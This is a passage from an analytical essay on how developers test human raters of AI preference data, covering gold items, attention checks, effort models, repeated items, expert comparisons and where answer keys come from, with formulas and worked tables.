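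Part of that growth may come from the method. Abraham and colleagues ranked the workers on the same items they then used to compare them, and the average worker had answered only about 83. Even if all workers were equally good, luck would put some in the best group and others in the worst, and the gap between those groups would be widest on closely split items, where luck matters most. Microsoft had also used these items for training or quality control, so it may have avoided items on which everyone was guessing. Because the majority answer was treated as correct, the "hardest" items are the ones workers disagreed on most, which can include contested items.

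Abraham and colleagues used the pattern to decide how many workers to ask about each item. If many votes have not produced a clear winner, the item is probably hard, so their algorithm raises the weight of good workers and lowers the weight of bad ones with each further vote. In simulations based on the table, this worked better than fixed weights, and changes of 5%, 10% and 20% per vote performed about equally well. The simulations were built so that workers differed most on hard items, which favoured the method.

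A developer without an answer key can try to estimate the curves from the labels alone. But in the two-parameter model, reversing every inferred answer and the sign of every ability and difficulty fits the labels equally well, while ranking the best raters as the worst. To avoid this reversal, Wullschleger and colleagues start their estimates from the majority vote, which works as long as the majority is usually right.

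The researchers fitted each model twice to six datasets, with and without the true answers, and checked how closely the two sets of estimates matched. Ability estimates matched well on every dataset except a set of 50,000 photographs with three labels each, the fewest in the study. That is a concern for preference data, where three to five labels per item is generous, although a single dataset cannot show that the number of labels was the cause. Difficulty estimates matched less consistently than ability estimates, discrimination estimates matched worse still, and estimates of the guessing floor were generally the worst. A developer who wants to select items for their discrimination should therefore not expect to identify them from labels alone, without the true answers.

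The fitted models inferred answers slightly better than majority vote did on the two datasets with two options. On film reviews that workers marked as positive or negative, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) rose from 0.889 for majority vote to 0.918 for the one-parameter model and 0.916 for the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing. On pairs of sentences where workers judged whether one followed from the other, the three-parameter model raised the score from 0.917 to 0.931, a gain within the margin of error. Item response models scored highest on four of all six datasets, usually by a small margin. The statistical models' advantage over majority vote grew when Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the annotators in a set of animal photographs with random ones.

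They also used the estimates to train classifiers. One method corrected for each annotator's likely errors, and another introduced items in order of difficulty as the classifier improved. The best result on the animal photographs was an F1 score of 0.825, up from 0.798 with majority labels. But across the six datasets together, no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Better labels offered little gain on the film reviews and sentence pairs, where a classifier called the oracle, presumably trained on the true answers, scored 0.697 and 0.677, compared with 0.688 and 0.682 for majority labels.

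### How many test items are enough

Every test item takes the place of an ordinary item that the rater could have labelled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how to balance the two when workers estimate numbers, such as prices, and each has a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If a worker answers L items, of which k have known answers, the error in the combined estimates is proportional to

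(1 + 1/k) / (L − k)

Giving a worker more items with known answers improves the correction for the worker's bias but leaves fewer answers to combine. The error is smallest when the number of known-answer items, k, is close to the square root of L, the total number of items the worker answers. A worker who answers 100 items should therefore get about ten with known answers. If the method must also estimate how erratic each worker is, k rises to about the square root of 3L, or 17 in 100.

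A method that also learns about workers from their agreement on ordinary items needs far fewer test items when its assumptions hold. In one simulation where they did not hold, it needed almost half of all answers to be on test items and still did worse than the simpler method. Liu and colleagues also found that 155 students estimating the prices of 80 household products all tended to guess too low, a shared error that agreement could not have exposed.

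Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, repeat the square-root rule as a rule of thumb. But it minimizes the error in combined numerical estimates, and a developer with a pass mark has a different problem. Suppose good raters match a sound key on 85% of the test items, weak raters match it on 70%, and the pass mark is 80%. The binomial distribution then gives these results:

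| Test items | Weak raters who pass | Good raters who fail | Weak raters among those who pass, if half of applicants are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 18% | 32% |
| 20 | 24% | 17% | 22% |
| 40 | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% | 2% |

An entrance test of ten items, the number the square-root rule gives for 100 labels, would admit more than a third of the weak raters. A test of 40 items is much better. If the test used preference items whose responses are close, it would need even more items.

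If the items are poorly chosen, the test must be longer to separate raters equally well. Suppose the developer picks items that are much harder for both raters, raising a(b − θ) in the three-parameter model by two, so that the good rater is right 62% of the time and the weak one 54%. The developer would then need about five times as many items. If the items are easier by the same amount, the raters are right 97% and 92% of the time, and the developer needs about twice as many. A developer who is unsure how difficult items are should therefore choose easier ones.

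The developer also needs more test items than any one rater will see. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers who repeatedly see items from a small gold pool begin to recognize and flag them. A rater who recognizes the test items can do well on them and rush through the rest.

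## Whether the test measures effort or ability

A low score can mean that a rater lacks ability (skill at finding the better response when trying) or effort (the share of items the rater actually judges). For example, a rater who prefers a punch recipe with ten times too much rum may not know how much rum punch needs, or may not have read the recipe. The label is equally wrong in both cases, and the rater loses the same number of points. This can be a problem for the third premise of the examination design, that the score measures the quality the developer wants in a rater.

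A developer would treat low effort and low ability differently. A careful rater who knows little chemistry can label recipes instead, while a chemist who rushes will be no better at recipes. Kazai and colleagues used speed to separate their sloppy workers from their incompetent ones, with a cutoff of 468 seconds for a batch of ten book pages, because both groups were right less than 60% of the time. Speed alone would not have been enough either, since the correlation between time and accuracy across all 155 workers was only 0.22.

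### Do careless workers fail easy items?

Han and colleagues assume that sloppy workers get easy items right, which is one reason they give those items little weight. Their examination therefore does not use easy items to catch careless workers and reserve harder ones for finding experts. If 2% of workers miss an item, its weight is 0.05, so failing ten such items counts against a worker no more than half as much as failing one moderately difficult item.

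The idea that easy items expose carelessness comes from attention checks and gold items. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI models that grade other models' writing, describes some typical ones. The researchers spoiled AI responses by attaching them to the wrong prompts, reversing the word order in every sentence or deleting up to a third of the characters. Anyone who looked at the result would rate it low. The team removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had other people redo their work.

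Both claims can be true because they describe different kinds of carelessness. Raters who skim will still notice that a response is gibberish or refuses a harmless request, so they will pass. Raters who click without reading will fail about half of all two-choice checks, however easy the checks are. Easy items therefore catch raters who don't read at all, while Han and colleagues' assumption holds for those who skim.

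Passing an attention check is also very weak evidence of ability. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German TikTok comments according to whether they mentioned immigrants and whether they portrayed them negatively. The attention checks told them which answers to select. The researchers excluded one candidate who passed only two of three checks, and another who passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone about which comments were negative (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance). The second candidate was evidently reading the items, but may have misunderstood the question or had a different standard for what counts as negative. The first may also have been attentive, since an attentive person who slips on one check in 20 will miss at least one of three about 14% of the time.

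Single checks are unreliable in larger samples too. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalysed a political survey with four checks, one of which told people to select both red and green as their favourite colour. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check, but the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Nakamura and Imai prove that three checks are enough to estimate the share of attentive people in a group, as long as errors on different checks are independent after accounting for attentiveness and background. Judging an individual takes more than three, because someone who guesses at random on three two-choice checks will pass them all one time in eight.

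### The coin-flip model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give effort an exact definition. With probability η (eta), the rater judges the item. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. A rater who judges chooses the favoured response with probability p, which is the share of careful people who prefer it. The overall chance of choosing the favoured response is then

q = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

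If p is 0.95, a rater with η = 0.9 chooses the favoured response 90.5% of the time. If the responses are equally good and p is 0.5, every rater chooses each one half the time, so the labels provide no information about effort.

The Fisher information formula that identified the best items for measuring ability also works for effort. As η rises, q rises at the rate p − ½, so one label provides this much information about η:

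I = (p − ½)² / (q(1 − q))

For a rater with η = 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Careful raters who choose the favoured response (p) | Information about effort | Items needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | about 2,400 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 540 |
| 81% | 0.56 | 180 |
| 90% | 1.33 | 75 |
| 95% | 2.36 | 42 |
| 99% | 4.32 | 23 |

An item with p = 0.95 is about 13 times as informative as one with p = 0.7. The ratio depends on the rater but is at least five, even for someone who always flips a coin. Clear items are more informative because a miss on them is strong evidence of carelessness. When 99% of careful raters agree, a coin-flipper is 50 times as likely as a careful rater to choose the minority response. When 70% agree, the coin-flipper is only 1.7 times as likely.

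The clearest items are best for measuring effort, which is the opposite of the examination design's advice. An item that splits careful raters 95/5 provides 57 times as much information about effort as one that splits them 60/40, but Han and colleagues' weights would give it only an eighth as much influence on the score. Items that the rater gets right about 81% of the time are best for measuring ability but poor for measuring effort.

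Developers often check a rater by having an expert relabel some of the rater's ordinary items. According to the model, this works badly when the responses are close. If a fully careful rater and the expert each choose the favoured response 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of items, while a rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert on 50%. If they each choose it 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5%.

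Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to check per rater in four preference datasets. In three of them, where most pairs were close, even an ideal test that used every item's true p needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the risk of misjudging the rater to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset had mostly clear pairs and needed far fewer. They point out that a developer who can afford to have experts check several hundred labels for each rater could have the experts do the labelling instead.

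Their alternative is to show raters some items twice and count how often they repeat their choice. This does not require an answer key or shared tastes. If a careful rater contradicts an earlier choice with probability δ/2, the chance of a repeated choice is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The method works well when δ is small, but in the experiment described earlier, in which people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, δ would be 0.64 if everyone was trying. A careful rater would then repeat 68% of choices and a rater flipping a coin would repeat 50%, a much smaller difference than clear gold items produce. Raters can also be consistent without effort, for example by always choosing the longer response.

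### Carelessness that isn't random

The longer-response habit would also violate the coin-flip model, which assumes that careless labels favour neither response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing coin-flip labels would change some close verdicts by chance, but should not produce a directional pattern. The inconsistent raters may have been careless in a biased way, or they may have held weak opinions that the wording or context could sway.

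Effort can also vary by degree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe the coin-flip model and a second one, in which a less committed rater is less sensitive to every difference in quality. This is the noisily rational model from the previous section, with commitment in place of rationality. Like Han and colleagues' sloppy workers, a half-committed rater in this model still gets very clear items right, so the clearest items are no longer best. The most informative items are those the rater gets right about 92% of the time.

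Survey researchers have found evidence that attention varies by degree. *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) gave eight attention checks to 2,526 Americans and fitted an item response model with attentiveness in place of ability. Four of the checks were short statements in a grid of opinion questions, such as "Two is greater than one", and 61% to 90% of people passed each. The other four were separate questions that required closer reading, and 25% to 58% passed each. The grid checks were good at distinguishing the least attentive people from everyone else, while the separate questions distinguished moderately attentive people from highly attentive ones. Two checks of each kind worked nearly as well as all eight.

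How much attention people needed depended on the task. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's answers, the least attentive fifth hardly reacted to the wording, but even people who had probably skimmed it reacted. On long questions where one answer scale ran in the opposite direction from the others, the least attentive fifth answered far less consistently than the next fifth. Consistency changed little across the middle three-fifths but was much higher among the most attentive fifth.

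Choosing between two long AI responses can require close reading, so a developer needs some test items that are clear to anyone who reads them properly but not at a glance. Suppose one punch recipe is excellent until the last line, which says to stir in a cup of dish soap. Raters don't need to know about cocktails to reject it, so nearly every careful rater will choose the other recipe, but someone who reads only the opening lines will have to guess. In the coin-flip model this is an ideal item, with p close to 1, and it catches people who skim as well as people who don't read.

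### Gold items chosen by a reward model

Finding clear items by hand takes time. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose that an existing reward model choose them. They set two requirements for gold items:

- **A certain answer.** If careful people disagree, the developer can't tell whether a rater was thoughtful or guessing. Their examples of unsuitable items include two similar histories of the bed.
- **The same format as ordinary items.** Otherwise raters could spot the gold items.

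The developer keeps the items on which the reward model's probabilities are furthest from 50%. To test this selection method, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. On the tenth of items where the model was most certain, its choices matched the labels more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Results were similar for two other reward models. Most of the labels came from people, but GPT-4 supplied those in one dataset.

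Agreement of 90% still leaves room for errors in the answer key. If the reward model is confidently wrong about one gold item in ten, a perfect rater will appear to get those items wrong. The model's confidence may also come from a bias toward, for example, long responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected items before use, which should catch some of these problems.

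They then tried the method on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each chose the safer response in nine pairs of AI responses to risky requests. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and participants who got both right earned a bonus. Half the participants saw gold items that the reward model had rated as more than 99.99% certain. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

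The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven pairs by comparing participants' choices with the dataset's labels:

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that realistic gold items are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one item per person. With 45 people in each half and seven items per person, chance alone would give that difference a standard error of about five points, even if equal numbers of people had passed and failed.

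Two gold items are also far too few to judge an individual. A rater who flips a coin every time gets both right a quarter of the time. If the answers are obvious to anyone who looks, a rater who judges only 80% of items and flips a coin for the rest gets both right 81% of the time. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items for real use.

The seven ordinary items also limit the conclusion. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the labelled response a probability above 90%, so these items had fairly clear answers too. If careful people would match the labels on 95% of them, the coin-flip model implies that participants who passed the realistic gold items judged about 94% of the ordinary items rather than guessing, and those who failed judged about 69%. The experiment therefore links effort on clear items to effort on other clear items, but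 does not show whether the people who passed would do well on difficult ones. People may also have disagreed about the better response to at least one ordinary item, which asked how to shame a political opponent in a debate, because both responses offered ways to do it.

### A test in two parts

A developer who wants to know about both qualities can use clear items to measure effort and moderately difficult ones to measure ability. Let S again be the chance that a rater who tries sees which response is better. If the rater guesses on every other item, the chance of a right answer is

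q = ½ + ηS/2

A rater's score depends on effort multiplied by ability, so results at a single level of difficulty can't separate the two. A rater who is right 80% of the time could be trying on every item and seeing the answer on 60% of them, or trying on only 60% and always seeing it, and guessing on the rest in either case. On very clear items, S, the chance that a rater who tries will see the answer, is close to 1 for everybody, so the score depends only on effort. The developer can then divide effort out of the result on the harder items to estimate ability.

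Consider two raters who take a test with equal numbers of clear and moderately difficult items:

| | Careful but less able | Able but careless |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (η) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of seeing the answer on moderate items (S) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Score on clear items | 100% | 85% |
| Score on moderate items | 70% | 85% |
| Combined score | 85% | 85% |

A careless rater and a less able one can get the same combined score, even though their errors would affect the preference data differently. The careless rater's random answers only weaken a measured preference, while the less able rater's errors could reverse it on harder items if other raters make the same errors. The examination design gives most of the weight to moderate items, so it would favour the careless rater without revealing the carelessness.

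Measuring effort takes fairly few items. If the developer allows one mistake on 20 clear items, the careless rater in the table passes 18% of the time, compared with 94% for a careful rater who gets one clear item in 50 wrong. Correcting an ability score for low effort is much harder, because the errors in both measurements combine. With 20 items of each kind, the estimate of the careless rater's S would have a standard error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would do better to screen raters with the clear items first and measure ability only among those who pass.

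Psychometricians also use a more refined method, judging effort separately for each answer. Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced a model that uses response times to identify rapid guesses. The model gives a rapid guess a fixed chance of being right, such as one half when there are two options. For other answers, the chance depends on ability, as in the usual models. In one real and one simulated dataset with rapid guessing, the model fitted better than the standard three-parameter model, and its ability estimates agreed more closely with other measures of ability.

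Classifying a person's answers as effortful or as guesses can affect the estimated ability more than the answers themselves. Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022), in *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, give the example of a simulated person who got five of seven items right. The estimated ability was 1.0 if the answers were treated as effortful and −1.1, the level of random guessing with four options, if they were treated as guesses. One rule they describe counts the fastest tenth of answers to each item as rapid guesses, which it would do even if everyone had tried. With preference items, this rule might penalize raters who read quickly.

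Checking response speed also misses some careless answers. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* notes that people can answer slowly without engaging with the question, and that engagement varies by item as well as by person. Accuracy alone can also mislead. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) found that disengaged students could produce answers that looked statistically like random guessing, and argues for additional evidence of engagement. For preference raters, that evidence could include the written justifications that Zhang and colleagues collected.

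The two-part test also relies on a simplifying assumption by Liu, Wang and colleagues that a rater puts the same effort into every item. Research on exams suggests otherwise. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* cites one study in which effort fell as items became harder, and another in which less able people made more rapid guesses. If preference raters behave the same way, their scores on clear items will overstate how hard they try on difficult ones. A rater who judges every clear item, but gives up and guesses on half of the moderate ones and sees the answer on 80% of the rest, would score 100% and 70%, the same as the careful but less able rater in the table, despite having twice the ability.

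## Whether a preference item has a correct answer

A developer needs an answer key to score raters on test items, so the first premise of the examination design is that enough preference items have correct answers to fill a test. Few people would dispute the key for an item in which one response gives a punch recipe containing dish soap. But the design relies on moderately difficult items, where a sizeable minority of raters disagree with the key, and whether those raters are wrong depends on where the key came from.

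### Five sources of an answer key

| Source of the key | Example item | What a "wrong" answer means |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Two answers about a medicine, identical except that one gives ten times the safe dose | The rater didn't know the dose or didn't notice the error |
| A written guideline | The guideline forbids financial advice. One response names a share to buy, and the other explains how shares work | The rater misread, forgot or rejected the rule |
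| The developer's own label | Two equally good punch recipes, one in an excited tone and one in a neutral tone | The rater's taste differs from the developer's |
| The majority's label | Two replies that quote a popular song, one with an offensive word in full and one with a blank in its place | The rater is in the minority |
| A reward model's prediction | Two dinner suggestions, one of which uses the AI's stored notes about the user | The rater chose differently from what the model learned from earlier labels |

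Facts make the most reliable answer key because they don't depend on anyone's preferences. But they show only which response is accurate, and raters usually have to say which is better overall. Advice to take a tenfold overdose outweighs any difference in style, but a wrong publication date might not, so a rater who prefers the livelier of two book summaries may have noticed that its date is wrong. The developer can avoid this problem by making the responses otherwise identical or by asking only which one is accurate. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included another kind of item with a certain answer, a pair of identical responses. That study asked people how similar the responses were, but a preference project that lets raters call two responses equal could use the same check.

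A guideline can turn a matter of taste into something closer to a fact. Coyne recounts that raters at DeepMind judged whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Naming a share to buy clearly breaks that rule, but raters who all follow it could disagree about whether a response breaks it by mentioning that young people usually hold more shares than retired people do. When many careful raters get such an item wrong, the guideline may be too vague.

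The developer's label can serve as the answer key for any item, even when no fact or rule determines the answer. The score then measures how well a rater shares or predicts the developer's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues measured this when they hired raters for InstructGPT.

The majority's label is also easy to obtain, but using it as the correct answer treats a difference in taste as an error. If 60% of careful people prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other, two in five careful raters will fail the item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended prompts, found that the spread of labels varied substantially between examples, and notes that several responses may be equally valid. A large sample doesn't make the minority wrong. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured how people feel about different ways of placing advertisements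 in AI responses. Random halves of its labels gave nearly the same overall preferences (a reliability of 0.97 to 0.98), so the overall preference is stable, but people who dislike the most popular placement still haven't made a mistake.

A reward model is the cheapest source of an answer key. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that when a reward model is very certain and matches the recorded labels, the item must be unambiguous. But a reward model can be biased about a whole class of items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with personal information about them and one without. On pairs where people had called one answer much better, existing reward models predicted their choices only 58.8% of the time on average. The models also picked the personalized answer substantially more often than people did. The 58.8%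 figure covers all the pairs with a strong preference, so the models may have done better on the ones they were most certain about. Still, a developer who used their predictions as an answer key would have marked people wrong about which answer to their own question they preferred.

All five keys would agree on the dish-soap recipe, but they can conflict on harder items. If most raters overlook the excess rum in a punch recipe, the majority label will favour that recipe, and so may a reward model trained on their labels. A rater who notices the rum would be factually correct but wrong according to those two keys.

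### Whose judgment the rater gives

Which of these answer keys is legitimate depends partly on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play. In the role Coyne calls extension, raters answer as they think the system's designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. The designers can therefore legitimately test raters on anything, including tone, using their own labels as the key, and remove raters who diverge too much. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

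When a rater's label serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose is safe, raters need expertise, and a developer may test them for it. But the answer key has to come from the facts. If a developer is wrong about a dose and fails a pharmacist for disagreeing, it loses the evidence it hired the pharmacist to provide.

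Raters can also give evidence about what a community believes or values, such as whether people find a word offensive. The usual way to learn this is to ask a representative sample, and then there is no correct opinion to test for. Coyne also mentions people who are unusually good at judging what others think. A developer could test such people by asking them to predict survey results. The majority's answer would then be a valid answer key, because the question is what most people think.

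In the authority role, raters decide how the system should behave. Their right to decide comes from being a random, representative group, so Coyne advises against developer-written answer keys and measures of agreement. A test of opinions would return the decision to the developer. A test of effort seems compatible with this role, since it checks whether raters have read the responses, not which one they favour. But it could make the group less representative if people who fail tend to hold different views from those who pass.

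The right role depends on the question. Coyne recommends the evidence role for doses and offensive words, and the extension role for tone, because there is no correct tone and a company has some right to decide its product's tone. Coyne thinks the authority role fits the question of whether an AI should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but it does not determine whether the AI should take a stance.

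A single preference item can raise several of these questions at once, so Coyne suggests collecting a separate judgment on each quality. Tests would then be easier to defend, because pharmacists could write the answer key for doses and the developer could write the one for tone. Coyne acknowledges that this does not settle how much accuracy should count against tone when they conflict. Raters make that trade-off whenever they mark one response as better overall. An answer key for overall preference is therefore defensible only if one consideration clearly dominates or if raters are supposed to copy the developer's trade-offs.

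Raters also need to know whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne points out leaves this unclear. A rater who fails a test after such instructions may have judged correctly by a different standard from the one the test used. Asking "Which best fits company policy?", one of Coyne's sample questions, would make the standard clear.

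### Labels without a preference

Raters can have full authority to decide and still have no preference to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often. The paper draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant when they have no opinion.

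Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what people value, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, fall between the two. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers labels from people who misunderstood the task or didn't read the response.

They propose four checks, each of which asks for the same judgment in a different way:

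- **Time.** The rater sees the same item again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- **Wording.** The rater sees a version with the same meaning in different words. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- **Order.** The two responses change places. A rater who always clicks on the left will contradict every earlier choice.
- **Related items.** The rater judges several items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the rater has no settled position on it.

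To apply the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of near-identical prompts that the same person had scored, they found 136 with scores at least 15 points apart. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, so people may have had good reasons for many of the differences. They examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were the same. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

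Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification is partly circular because the researchers called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer anything, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges fell into that category. Someone who scores a greeting erratically might still choose consistently between a good greeting and a bad one. The researchers accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear.

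The researchers applied the wording check to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

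The finding in the previous section that removing the most inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm also comes from PluriHarms, which uses "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. PluriHarms measured how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation across randomly chosen prompts that the same person had rated. Giving 20 to a request for a neighbour's name and 95 to a request for a stranger's medical records raises a rater's ratio, although both scores may be carefully considered. The measure can therefore penalize people for telling mild cases from serious ones.

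The more consistent half of raters gave higher harm scores, but this doesn't show that they were right. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. A filter meant to remove unreliable raters can therefore change which views prevail, which would be a serious problem for a project that wants a representative group. Raters varied continuously, with no distinct group of bad ones, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

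*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides more direct evidence, because its ten returning participants repeated actual preference items. After three days, they made the same choice 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had originally called one response much better and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, chance could explain that difference. Some of the changed answers may not have been reversals, since answering "about the same" the second time would also count as a change.

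The low figure is still striking because the researchers had an AI model screen 100 pairs of responses per person and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. People were also judging replies to their own questions, so no one else could have known the right choices better.

Such instability limits how well a rater can do on any test. Suppose a rater has a fixed probability of choosing response A on each item, chooses independently each time, and repeats 68% of their choices. Even a key written for that rater, listing the response they choose more often on each item, would match only 68% to 80% of their choices. The match is 80% if the rater favors one response 80% of the time on every item, and 68% if they are certain about 36% of the items and choose at random on the rest. On items like these, a pass mark of 80% would fail many raters even if the key were based on their own preferences.

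### Checking a rater against an expert

A developer without a key often has an expert relabel some of a rater's items. Liu, Wang and colleagues work out how often the two will agree. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response, and p_e the chance that the expert does. In the coin-flip model, a rater with effort η chooses the first response with probability q = ½ + η(p − ½). The rater and the expert agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second, which has the probability q·p_e + (1 − q)(1 − p_e). Substituting for q gives

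Agreement = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

If both probabilities are 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, as the previous section noted. The formula also applies when the expert's tastes differ from the raters'. If careful raters prefer the first response 70% of the time and the expert prefers it only 30% of the time, a fully careful rater will agree with the expert on 42% of such items and someone who flips a coin will agree on 50%, so trying harder lowers the score. If half the items are of this kind and the expert shares the raters' leaning on the other half, the two effects cancel and agreement provides no information about effort.

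Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate how well any test of a rater's labels could do. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a rater with full effort from one who judges only 80% of items. With n labels, the chance of passing the careless rater plus the chance of failing the careful one is at least

½ · exp(−nD)

where D measures how different the two raters' labels look. For items that split careful people 70/30, D is only 0.0037. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 34% with 100 labels, and at least 8% with 500. For items that split them 95/5, D is 0.059, and 50 labels can bring the limit down to 3%.

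The previous section's estimate of 100 to 500 labels per rater comes from this calculation. It applied to the PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra datasets but not to the clearer pairs in Skywork. The estimate is optimistic because no expert knows every item's true p. It also relies on preference models' predictions wherever a dataset did not include probabilities. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean relabelling several hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues add that if experts did all the labelling, the developer would need a way to assess the experts.

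### Asking the same rater twice

Repeating items, the alternative that Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer, can be put on the same scale as the expert check. In both, the chance of agreement is

½ + cη/2

where a larger c means that each label says more about effort. For an expert check, c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). For repeated items, c = 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater contradicts an earlier choice. For a rater who judges 90% of items, the number of labels needed to estimate effort with a standard error of 0.1 would be:

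| Check | Chance that a fully careful rater agrees | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert; both choose the favoured response 70% of the time | 58% | 3,800 |
| Expert; both choose it 80% of the time | 68% | 690 |
| Repeated items; careful raters as consistent as the ten people in the three-day test | 68% | 690 |
| Expert; both choose it 95% of the time | 90.5% | 71 |
| Repeated items; δ = 0.02 | 99% | 23 |

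Repeated items therefore work better than comparison with an expert when people disagree because their tastes differ, but not when their preferences are weak. Suppose an item splits careful people 70/30. If 70% of them always prefer response A and the others always prefer B, each will make the same choice every time, and the method works very well. If instead each person wavers and chooses A 70% of the time, a careful rater will repeat a choice only 58% of the time, which is also how often they would agree with an equally undecided expert.

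Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small. They set it to 0.02 in their main simulations of how to pay raters and also tried values up to 0.20. The three-day test implies a δ of 0.64. That figure comes from ten people and one unusual task, but if δ were that high, the method would be impractical for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If the developer required at least 14 matching choices out of 20, about 94% of raters who choose at random would fail, but so would 47% of careful raters who repeat 68% of their choices.

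Repeats can also help the developer choose test items. If many otherwise consistent raters change their minds about the same item, it probably has no answer stable enough for an answer key, and the developer can drop it before scoring anyone.

The method's main weakness is that raters can be consistently wrong. Someone who believes that punch needs ten times the usual rum will choose the same recipe every time. Raters can also be consistent but apply different standards. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that consistency is necessary for a valid label but not sufficient. A rater who follows a simple rule, such as always picking the longer response, can even look better than a careful rater, and swapping the order of the responses won't reveal the problem. To catch that rater, the developer needs items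 whose longer response contains a serious factual error, and so needs an answer key.

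## When experts disagree on hard items

Scoring raters against an answer key can identify those who are consistently wrong, but it also penalizes any expert who rejects the keyed answer. The fourth premise of the examination design is that hard items don't penalize experts this way, because at worst an expert guesses. In the formula that Han and colleagues use, a worker whose ability is at least 1/k, where k is the number of options, does at least as well as guessing on every item, however hard. A more able worker also never does worse than a less able one.

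If this is right, experts and novices both average four correct answers on eight two-choice items where everyone guesses, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Giving those items little weight reduces this noise without putting experts at a disadvantage.

### Four reasons to miss the keyed answer

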